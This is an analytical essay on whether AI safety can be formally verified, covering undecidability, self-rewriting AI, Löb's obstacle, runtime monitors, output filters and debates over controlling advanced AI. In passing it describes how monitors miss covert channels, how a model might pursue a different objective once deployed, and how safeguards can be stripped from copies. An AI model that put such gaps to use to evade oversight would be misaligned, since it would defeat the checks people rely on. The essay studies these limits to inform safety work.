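None of this conflicts with the undecidability results. The verifier doesn't have to approve every safe AI, because developers can discard a design that lacks a proof and try another.

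The main objection is that the proof covers only a model of the machine, and the model may not match what happens in the world. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, and the model assumes that its brakes always slow it by 4 metres per second every second. A verifier can then prove that the robot stops within half a metre, so it never hits anyone farther away than that when it starts braking. If spilled oil makes the brakes only a quarter as effective, the robot takes 2 metres to stop and may hit someone, even though the proof contains no error.

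Supporters can reply that a model need not be exact, as long as it covers everything that might happen. The warehouse model could let the braking rate be as low as 0.5 metres per second squared. The robot would then need 4 metres to stop, or a quarter of a metre if it slowed to 0.5 metres per second near people. A separate monitor could measure the braking and shut the robot down if the rate fell below the assumed minimum. This is a good answer for warehouse robots, although it makes them slower.

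The case for proving one machine safe is much less convincing when that machine is an AI that talks to people. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. If a model allowed for every possible human reaction, it would include someone starting a war after reading a cake recipe, so no recipe could be proved safe. A narrower model would have to predict what people do with what they read, and no one has a model of people reliable enough to support a proof. Hardware that requires proofs might still protect particular dangerous equipment, such as a machine that makes DNA to order, without anyone having to predict what the AI tells people.

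The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed this work with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. But the clearest progress in 2025 and 2026 has been in finding proofs. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that, a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. If AI can write 17 million lines of correct proof, the 200,000 lines behind seL4 no longer look like a serious obstacle, and Tegmark and Omohundro's hope of handing this work to AI seems much more realistic than it did in 2023.

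Mathematicians had agreed on an exact statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for more than a century. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a general-purpose AI to be safe, or a model of the world in which to prove that one is. Faster proof-finding will probably help first with software such as kernels, compilers and the programs that confine AI agents, since engineers can already specify much of what these should do.

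## Does a proof of safety survive when the machine rewrites itself?

A proof about a kernel or a compiler applies to one version of the code. An AI that rewrites its own code needs a new proof for each version, or one proof that covers them all. In the second half of his preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify a general AI through all its rewrites. The preprint is archived on Zenodo with no journal listed, and it seems to have drawn no published reply.

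### Rewriting as a function

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a rule Φ, which a program can compute for every input. Φ takes a machine's description x and returns Φ(x), the description of its next version. Applying Φ repeatedly gives a sequence of versions. He calls the sequence static from some point on if all later versions compute the same function, even if their code keeps changing.

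His theorem starts from a set of functions that count as safe. A rewrite preserves a machine's status if the machine and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem is that no program can decide, for every machine, whether the rewrite preserves its status, if three conditions hold:

- If two machines compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- A machine that never gives any output is unsafe, and so is its next version.
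- At least one safe machine has an unsafe next version.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to preservation instead of safety. The first condition says that preservation depends only on the function a machine computes, which makes it a semantic trait. The other two conditions ensure that some machines have the trait and some lack it. Preservation is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem.

This is correct, but it does not follow, as Gumbau Mezquita infers, that no algorithm can decide whether a machine already known to be safe will have a safe next version. In his own example, a machine is safe if it answers every input, and the rewriting rule produces a version that answers at most the input 0. Every safe machine then becomes unsafe, so a program that always prints "no" is right about all of them. Preservation is undecidable here only because no program can decide which machines are safe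 to begin with.

The stronger claim holds for some rules. For any Turing machine T, we can write a program that takes a number n and outputs 1 if T halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input and never outputs "DELETE". It is easy to prove that all these programs are safe. Suppose also that the rule replaces every output of 1 with "DELETE". The next version is then safe if and only if T never halts, so no program can decide which of these safe programs will stay safe.

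### Generality or lasting certification?

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever". He argues that a system can be given lasting certification only once it is static, and that a static system is no longer general.

This argument goes from a claim about all machines together to a claim about each one. An AI could pass all its outputs through the earlier filter that replaces "DELETE" with "BLOCKED", and its rule for rewriting itself could change everything except that filter. Its versions may keep changing forever, and each may be able to run any program, yet one short proof shows that none ever outputs "DELETE".

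Gumbau Mezquita partly concedes this. He writes that his theorem may not apply if the rule allows only a fixed set of changes, though the AI would lose some capacity for self-improvement. He could still deny that the filtered AI is general, because he defines generality to include unrestricted self-modification. But then the need to choose between generality and certification follows largely from his definition.

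The definition also has odd consequences. A universal machine can run every program, but it never rewrites itself, so it is static and would count as narrow. Any self-rewriting program can be replaced by a fixed one that keeps the original's current code in a file, runs it, and updates the file. The two behave identically, but only the original rewrites itself, unless the file counts as part of the program.

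### Proof before every rewrite

An AI could instead be allowed to rewrite any part of itself if it first proves that the new version is safe. If its axioms prove only true statements, a safe AI that follows this rule never becomes unsafe. The third condition of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem then fails, so the theorem does not rule out such a system.

He rightly objects that this option would make the AI forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex. He also says the repeated checks come with no general guarantee of correctness, but that seems wrong if the proof checker is reliable. However, nobody can guarantee that a safe version will have a proof the AI can find. The AI also has to wait for the check to finish, because otherwise, as he points out, it acts for a while under a version that nobody has certified.

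The best-known design of this kind comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine begins with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the machine can expect to do over the rest of its life. It works as follows:

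1. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites along with attempted proofs.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search.
3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the environment rewards the machine for pressing a lever, but the machine's initial strategy needs a very long set-up phase. A short proof can show that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

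Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another. Waiting includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof already covers those alternatives. It must also cover everything the new version will do, including its own later rewrites. For the same reason, the machine cannot switch to a utility function that gives it huge rewards for nothing, unless the switch is better according to its present function.

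The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent description of the environment can still be false, like the assumption about the warehouse robot's brakes. The theorem is also about utility, and a rewrite can be useful without being safe. To guarantee safety, the designers would have to build it into the utility function or require a separate proof of it.

### What a gate misses

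Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that any such machine misses infinitely many improvements. They study a gate, a program that always stops and decides whether to replace a program p with a program q. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

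No gate can approve all improvements and nothing else. A candidate program can defeat the gate by running the gate on its own code, as Cohen's virus did with the detector. A gate that requires proofs avoids wrong approvals, but it has to reject some real improvements. Suppose a new program q is better than the old program p if q outputs 1 and p never does. Approving q then requires a proof that p never outputs 1, and no program can confirm this in every case where it is true. The missing proofs in this example are all about p, since anyone can confirm that q outputs 1 by running it.

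If the gate allows each program a fixed time and considers a fixed number of candidates, it can run them all and compare the scores they reach in that time. But Moser and colleagues show that this timed score can rise at every rewrite while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first version solves them all but takes too long on each. Its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each rewrite makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another, so after five rewrites both scores are 5. Each rewrite could come with a valid proof that it raised the timed score. They recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

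### The Löb obstacle

A Gödel machine faces a further difficulty when its successor will also act on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like repeating tiles. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 obstructs the simplest design.

Suppose machine A takes an action only if a set of axioms T proves that the action is safe. The machine considers building a more capable successor, B, with the same axioms and rule.

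1. A cannot foresee everything B will do. It knows only that B will take an action if T proves that action safe, and not otherwise.
2. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".
3. A relies on T for all its conclusions, so T has to prove this principle.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T already proves S.
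5. T can therefore prove the principle only for actions that it already proves safe. A would have to work out B's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable machine.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's theorem that consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add the axiom "S is false". The enlarged set then proves that T does not prove S. The enlarged set is inconsistent exactly when T proves S, so it also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, and so T proves S.

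The obstacle makes a Gödel machine overcautious rather than dangerous. Schmidhuber's theorem still covers every rewrite the machine makes, but the machine may be able to prove only a few rewrites useful. Some improvements should avoid the problem. One that Schmidhuber mentions is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. If the new version would find the same proofs sooner, the machine may be able to prove that the change is an improvement without first proving that those proofs are right.

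The filtered AI also avoids this obstacle, because its safety doesn't depend on its reasoning. So does an AI with a permanent checker that requires a proof of safety for each new version. People who believe the axioms can conclude that every version will be safe, even though the axioms can't be used to prove their own reliability. The obstacle returns if the AI is to replace the checker with one that uses the same axioms and must first prove that the new checker's approvals will be correct.

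### Partial solutions

One approach gives each successor weaker axioms. T₁ consists of the starting axioms, T₀, plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but after ten rewrites the machine has only T₀ and cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀.

According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. A machine that reasons with all of ZFC could therefore trust a successor that uses a fixed finite set of those axioms, at least about statements such as "this program never outputs DELETE". If the successor proved that statement and the program did output DELETE, the record of the run would give a contradictory proof from the same axioms, provided they included basic arithmetic.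 But the successor is again weaker than the machine that built it.

Another approach changes what the machine must prove before it acts. For any text g, T can prove that g is not a proof of 0 = 1. If g isn't one, T can show this by checking it, and if g is one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. T can also prove that it has such a proof for every g. But a consistent T cannot prove the single statement that no text is a proof of 0 = 1. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that a machine could reasonably act on a proof that every case is provable, just as if it had proved the general statement. This helps in some cases, but by Löb's theorem, no consistent extension of T can prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the extension proves it.

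Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

It may be better to replace the proof that a successor is safe with a judgement that it probably is, as two approaches would. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that revises its estimates in response to arguments weaker than proofs. Löb's theorem does not seem to stop such a program from trusting itself, but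 nobody yet has a clear enough picture of how it would work.

### Does every supervisor need another supervisor?

People could also have a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces an unconditional certificate. He holds that an adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI that rewrites itself, and by his theorem on rewriting, no algorithm can certify that such an AI will remain a good supervisor. Adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level, and nobody checks the one at the top. He applies this argument to proposals such as AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

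He requires such a powerful supervisor because he thinks a weaker one checks only part of what a machine does. If a supervisor always tests the same finite set of inputs, a rewrite can change the machine's answer to an input outside that set without the supervisor ever detecting it. This is a good objection to relying on tests, but a proof checker does not sample the machine's behaviour. It reads a finite program and a finite proof, and the proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for the filter.

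A proof checker can also be far simpler than the machine it checks. Its work is routine enough that the checker could be written in the Loop language. The checker cannot run arbitrary programs and does not need to rewrite itself, so the theorem on rewriting does not apply to it. If the supervised AI supplies the proof, the regress ends with a checker short enough for people to read and axioms they have reason to believe. People still have to trust the checker and the axioms, but they don't need another AI to check either one.

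His premise is more plausible when nobody can state the safety requirement as a theorem. To tell whether an AI's medical advice is subtly manipulative, a supervisor may need to understand medicine and people about as well as the AI does. A proof checker can't help with that, and it is fair to ask who will check the supervisor. But the theorem on rewriting doesn't resolve that question either, because it assumes an exact definition of which functions are safe.

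## What can a guarantee of AI safety still claim?

An ideal verifier for AI systems would be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and guaranteed to give an answer. If safety is undecidable, no program has all three properties. The usual ways of checking software each lack at least one of them.

### Which property to give up

Static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it, usually gives up completeness, meaning that it rejects some safe programs. Suppose a vehicle must never exceed 30 km/h, and its program reads a number x between 0 and 10 and sets the speed to 30 + x − x. A simple analysis tracks only the range of each quantity. The range of 30 + x is 30 to 40, and subtracting a number between 0 and 10 gives a range of 20 to 40. The analysis therefore rejects the program, although the speed is always 30. The analysis always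 finishes, because if a loop keeps widening a range, the analysis stops calculating that range and treats the quantity as unlimited.

Engineers often justify such approximations by saying that the exact question is undecidable. In *On Undecidability Results of Real Programming Languages*, Kirner, Zimmermann and Richter argue that it is decidable for some languages used in embedded devices, the small computers inside other machines, because a finite-state model can represent programs in these languages. The answer may still take too long to compute.

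If a trait is undecidable, a sound verifier that always answers must reject infinitely many safe machines. If it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of them to the verifier, which would then decide the trait. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2014) uses this argument to show that every halting tester fails on infinitely many cases. But no single case makes every tester fail, because a programmer can always add the right answer for that case.

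Testing gives up soundness. Suppose a tester runs each machine on 1,000 inputs, for up to a million steps per input, and approves the machine unless it does harm in that time. The tester always finishes and approves every safe machine, but it also approves a machine that first does harm at step 1,000,001.

Random tests can still support a claim about how often a machine fails. If a machine failed on one input in 1,000, a tester who tried 3,000 random inputs would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no failure. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This applies only to inputs like those in the test, and attackers do not choose inputs at random. Melo and colleagues also warn that a large model might pursue the intended objective in training and a different one in use.

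A program that searches for proofs of safety will never certify an unsafe AI if its axioms are true, but it may run forever without finding a proof. If a verifier doesn't have to give an answer for every AI, it can be both sound and complete for semi-decidable traits, meaning that it confirms every AI that has the trait and no AI that lacks it. Eventually sending an ambulance to a given address is such a trait, but never outputting "DELETE" is not.

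| Method | Never approves an unsafe machine | Approves every safe machine | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing with a time limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proof search for harmlessness | Yes | No | No |

In practice, people stop a proof search after a while and leave the machine unapproved if no proof has been found. Every machine then gets a decision, but this rejects more safe machines than an unlimited search would. That tradeoff seems right when one wrong approval could be catastrophic, provided that some useful machines still pass.

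### Checking a machine while it runs

The watching control described earlier is a monitor. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step a program is about to take and can stop the program before that step.

One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to a second state that allows everything except sending.

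Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. These rules meet three conditions:

- Each run either obeys the rule or breaks it, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that the program does later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

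A rule against leaking information fails the first condition. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor can observe only what the program actually sends. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages at all after reading the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages. A rule that every user must eventually get access to a printer fails the third condition, because however long a user has waited, access could still come later.

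A monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds anyone waits for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the monitor cannot prevent a violation.

A violation may also be impossible to recognise. Suppose a program must never print the description of a machine that runs forever on a blank tape. Any violation happens at a definite step, but a monitor that always recognised one could be used to decide the halting problem. Schneider avoids such cases by assuming that a program can compute whether each step is allowed.

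He also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the designers have identified every way the program could send a message. Designers can easily miss one. For example, a monitor that checked only the network would not detect Lampson's program, which hid data in the bill for its services.

Some monitors can change a program's actions as well as stop it. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes edit automata, which can replace, suppress or insert actions. Unlike monitors that can only stop a program, they can enforce some rules that require something good to happen. At a level crossing, for example, an edit automaton could lower the barrier if the control program failed to.

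### What an output filter assumes

If their judge function J rejects an output, Melo and colleagues' filter replaces it with a default that J accepts. Users therefore receive only outputs that J accepts, and proving this doesn't require understanding the model.

One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the network sometimes gives numbers below 0 or above 1, a final step can force them into that range. This filter guarantees only what its judge checks, so the result is always a valid probability but may be a bad one. If a photograph of a dog scored 1.3, the filter would change the score to 1, which means the picture certainly shows a cat.

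The filter also works only if the model finishes, because otherwise J has nothing to evaluate. A time limit solves this problem. The other two assumptions, that a program can compute J and that every input has a safe default, are harder to meet.

J is trivial to write if it only has to check for a fixed list of forbidden strings. But nobody knows how to write a program that correctly judges whether advice is manipulative. If J must account for all later consequences, there may be no such program, as with the command to the dam's computer. J may also need to remember earlier outputs, since each half of a password could be harmless on its own.

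A chatbot usually has a safe default, because it can decline to answer. But in the case of Fox's school bus, every option hurts someone. J must still approve at least one, so the filter no longer guarantees that nobody gets hurt.

Melo and colleagues point out that the same construction can also make a system provably misaligned, by substituting outputs that J rejects. The proof of safety therefore applies to the model and filter together, and no longer holds if someone removes the filter.

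### Is a tiny error rate the best case?

Some methods can rule out certain errors entirely, so Alfonseca and colleagues were too pessimistic about them in remarking that the undecidability of harm leaves, at best, an arbitrarily small error rate. A sound verifier never wrongly approves a machine, and a filter with a correct judge never lets a forbidden output through. Valmari also notes that for programs up to any fixed size, some tester answers every halting question correctly, though possibly nobody knows which one.

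The remark is too optimistic about a checker that must answer "yes" or "no" for every program, if its error rate is the share of programs of a given size that it gets wrong. In *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (2005), Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler studied this rate for halting in what they call dense programming systems, where the programs that compute any given function make up at least a fixed share of all long programs.

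The main example is BF, a programming language with eight symbols. A BF program can begin with a loop that the computer always skips, because the first memory cell starts at 0. A programmer can fill this loop with any correct code without changing what the program does. Padding a ten-symbol program in this way alone produces at least one in every 69 billion correct programs of any sufficient length.

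Köhler and colleagues prove that, for dense systems, there is an error rate above zero that every tester reaches or exceeds at infinitely many program sizes. They also prove that for any target above zero, however small, some tester meets it at infinitely many other sizes. So testers can achieve arbitrarily small error rates at some sizes, but not at all large sizes.

Valmari reports a related limit for testers that never make a mistake but may answer "I don't know". The limit follows from work by Nancy Lynch in 1974 and holds for languages in which a program can carry a block of raw data at its end. For each such language, there is a fixed share above zero, the same for all testers, and every tester fails to decide at least that share of the programs up to any large enough size.

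This limit also applies to harm. A short program can run the code in its data block, prevent that code from doing harm, and call HarmHumans() if the code halts. The short program adds only a fixed number of symbols, so programs of this form make up at least a fixed share of the total. If a checker could decide which programs are harmful for all but a tiny share of them, anyone could use it to decide which programs halt for all but a tiny share, which is impossible.

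None of these theorems requires the unavoidable failure rate to be large enough to matter. It might be one in a trillion.

### Random programs and trained programs

A different way of counting gives a much more encouraging result. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) proved that a program can quickly settle the halting problem for a share of n-state Turing machines that approaches 100% as n grows. Their proof covers machines whose tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves left from there, it falls off and the computation ends without reaching the halting state.

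The proof works as follows:

1. Pick the rules of an n-state machine at random. If n is large, the machine will probably go through many steps before it enters any state twice.
2. Until then, it uses a new rule at every step, and each rule is equally likely to move the head left or right. The head therefore takes a random walk.
3. A random walk that starts at the left end eventually falls off with probability 1, by a theorem that George Pólya published in 1921.
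4. So almost every large machine falls off before it repeats a state. To find out whether a machine does this, a program only has to run it for n steps.

Half of all machines fall off the end of the tape on their first step. The method succeeds because almost all random machines are broken and of no practical use. It fails if the tape is endless in both directions, since there is no end to fall off. Bienvenu and colleagues (2015) point out that the corresponding universal machine is not optimal, which means that it cannot imitate every other machine with only a fixed increase in program length. Lynch's limit assumes an optimal system, so the two results do not conflict.

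Valmari makes the same point with an invented language, SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program consists of spaces, the computer runs it as ordinary C++. Otherwise, the program halts at once. Nearly every program in this language halts at once, so a tester that recognises these programs has a failure rate close to zero, even though it is no help with the programs that do anything.

*A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (Calude and Dumitrescu, 2018) assigns probabilities to running times. Its method computes a time limit such that programs that halt later have a total probability of at most, say, 1%. It then runs the program in question up to that limit. If the program has not stopped by then, the method classifies it as never halting.

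The 1% is a share of the chosen probability distribution, not necessarily the chance of a mistake about any particular program. In Calude and Dumitrescu's main example, a halting program has weight 2^(−x)/t, where x is its number in a list of all programs and t is its running time. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Before rescaling, all programs numbered above 100 have a combined weight below 2^(−100). The method could therefore be wrong about every long-running program of practical interest and still meet the 1% bound, unless hardly any of the first hundred programs halt in a reasonable time. Calude and Dumitrescu suggest testing a distribution against a sample of real running times. They also admit that the time limit may be very large.

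Trained AI systems are not a random sample from any of these collections. Developers choose a design and then adjust billions of numbers until the system does well on its training tasks. They discard programs that crash at once, which are the ones that make random programs easy to judge. To learn whether the remaining programs are harder or easier to verify than the average program, we would have to study training rather than count all programs.

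Selection can also turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful program in a million. If a developer produces ten million harmful candidates and keeps those that the checker approves, about ten will remain, all of them harmful. The same thing could happen less obviously if developers kept retraining a model until it passed a safety test.

### Safety cases and system cards

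Most guarantees offered about AI are narrower than the ones the theorems rule out. In a safety case, developers use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written such cases for railways and nuclear plants, and some researchers and companies now propose them for AI.

Suppose a company wants to let a coding assistant work on its files for a year. Its safety case might combine a proof that the assistant cannot write outside one folder, a test in which it did nothing destructive in 3,000 random tasks, and a plan for staff to restore lost files. The company might conclude that the chance of a serious loss during the year is below one in 10,000.

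This conclusion does not conflict with any undecidability theorem, because it concerns one system for one year and allows for failure. It could still be wrong, since the test tasks may be unlike the real ones or the backups may not work. The 3,000 tests alone would not support such a low figure, so the company would have to rely heavily on the proof and the backups.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new AI models, make weaker claims. They mostly describe how a model performed in particular tests, such as how often it refused dangerous requests. A refusal rate of 99% describes only the requests that were tested. To use it as evidence that the model is safe in use, a safety case must include an argument that those requests resemble what people will ask.

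Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, suggests that students test such claims by asking whether, taken literally, they would require someone to decide a non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. An advertisement for a scanner that correctly identifies every unsafe AI model fails this test because it would require such a decision. A claim that one chatbot never outputs "DELETE", because a filter removes the word, passes.

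Dougherty goes too far in concluding from Rice's theorem that guarantees about "aligned" behaviour "can never be total". The filtered chatbot does have a total guarantee, though only of a very modest property.

### Does it follow that nobody can control advanced AI?

Yampolskiy concludes that people can at best hope for "Safer AI", not AI that is 100% safe. He considers this insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake, because then "there is no such thing as partial safety". Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

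Yampolskiy's best argument is about the stakes. People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, but he expects them to get only one chance with a self-improving superintelligence. A failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter could also be intolerable for AI that could cause a catastrophe, because small risks add up with use. If each of 10,000 independent AI systems had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe within ten weeks would be slightly more likely than not.

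This is a strong reason to demand very good evidence before anyone builds such a machine, but it does not depend on undecidability. It would be just as strong if every question about programs were decidable but the answers took a billion years to compute.

Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that rewrites itself, because a solution for that case would also cover easier ones. But even if nobody can control such a system, people may still be able to control a less powerful AI that does most of what they want. Yampolskiy answers that technical progress will eventually force people to face the worst case. That is a prediction about what people will choose to build, and it can't be proved by a theorem about programs.

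Yampolskiy also offers a proof that explicit control, in which an AI carries out orders literally, is impossible. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying. This shows that no machine can follow every conceivable order. But a lift that obeys only floor numbers and "stop" is under control in any sense that matters to its passengers. Even the survey he wrote with Brcic lists the result as holding "under degenerate conditions".

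The best argument from Yampolskiy's critics is that a claim of impossibility has to cover every possible design. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about AI, as saying that one counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. The Cambridge reply to Alfonseca and colleagues also relies on the distinction between arbitrary programs and those that engineers choose. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the failure to solve alignment so far is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

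The critics are right about the theorems. But they have not produced a design for a superintelligent machine with a convincing argument that it is safe, which is the kind of counterexample that would reassure Yampolskiy. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI describe how someone might look for such a design and argument.

A regulator cannot have a program that correctly judges the safety of every AI system, but it can require developers to supply a proof or other good evidence of safety and refuse any system that lacks it. This works only for people who ask permission. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that someone could remove the proven safeguards from a system and distribute the altered copy too widely for anyone to recall it. Preventing that requires security and law enforcement, and would be just as difficult with a perfect verifier.
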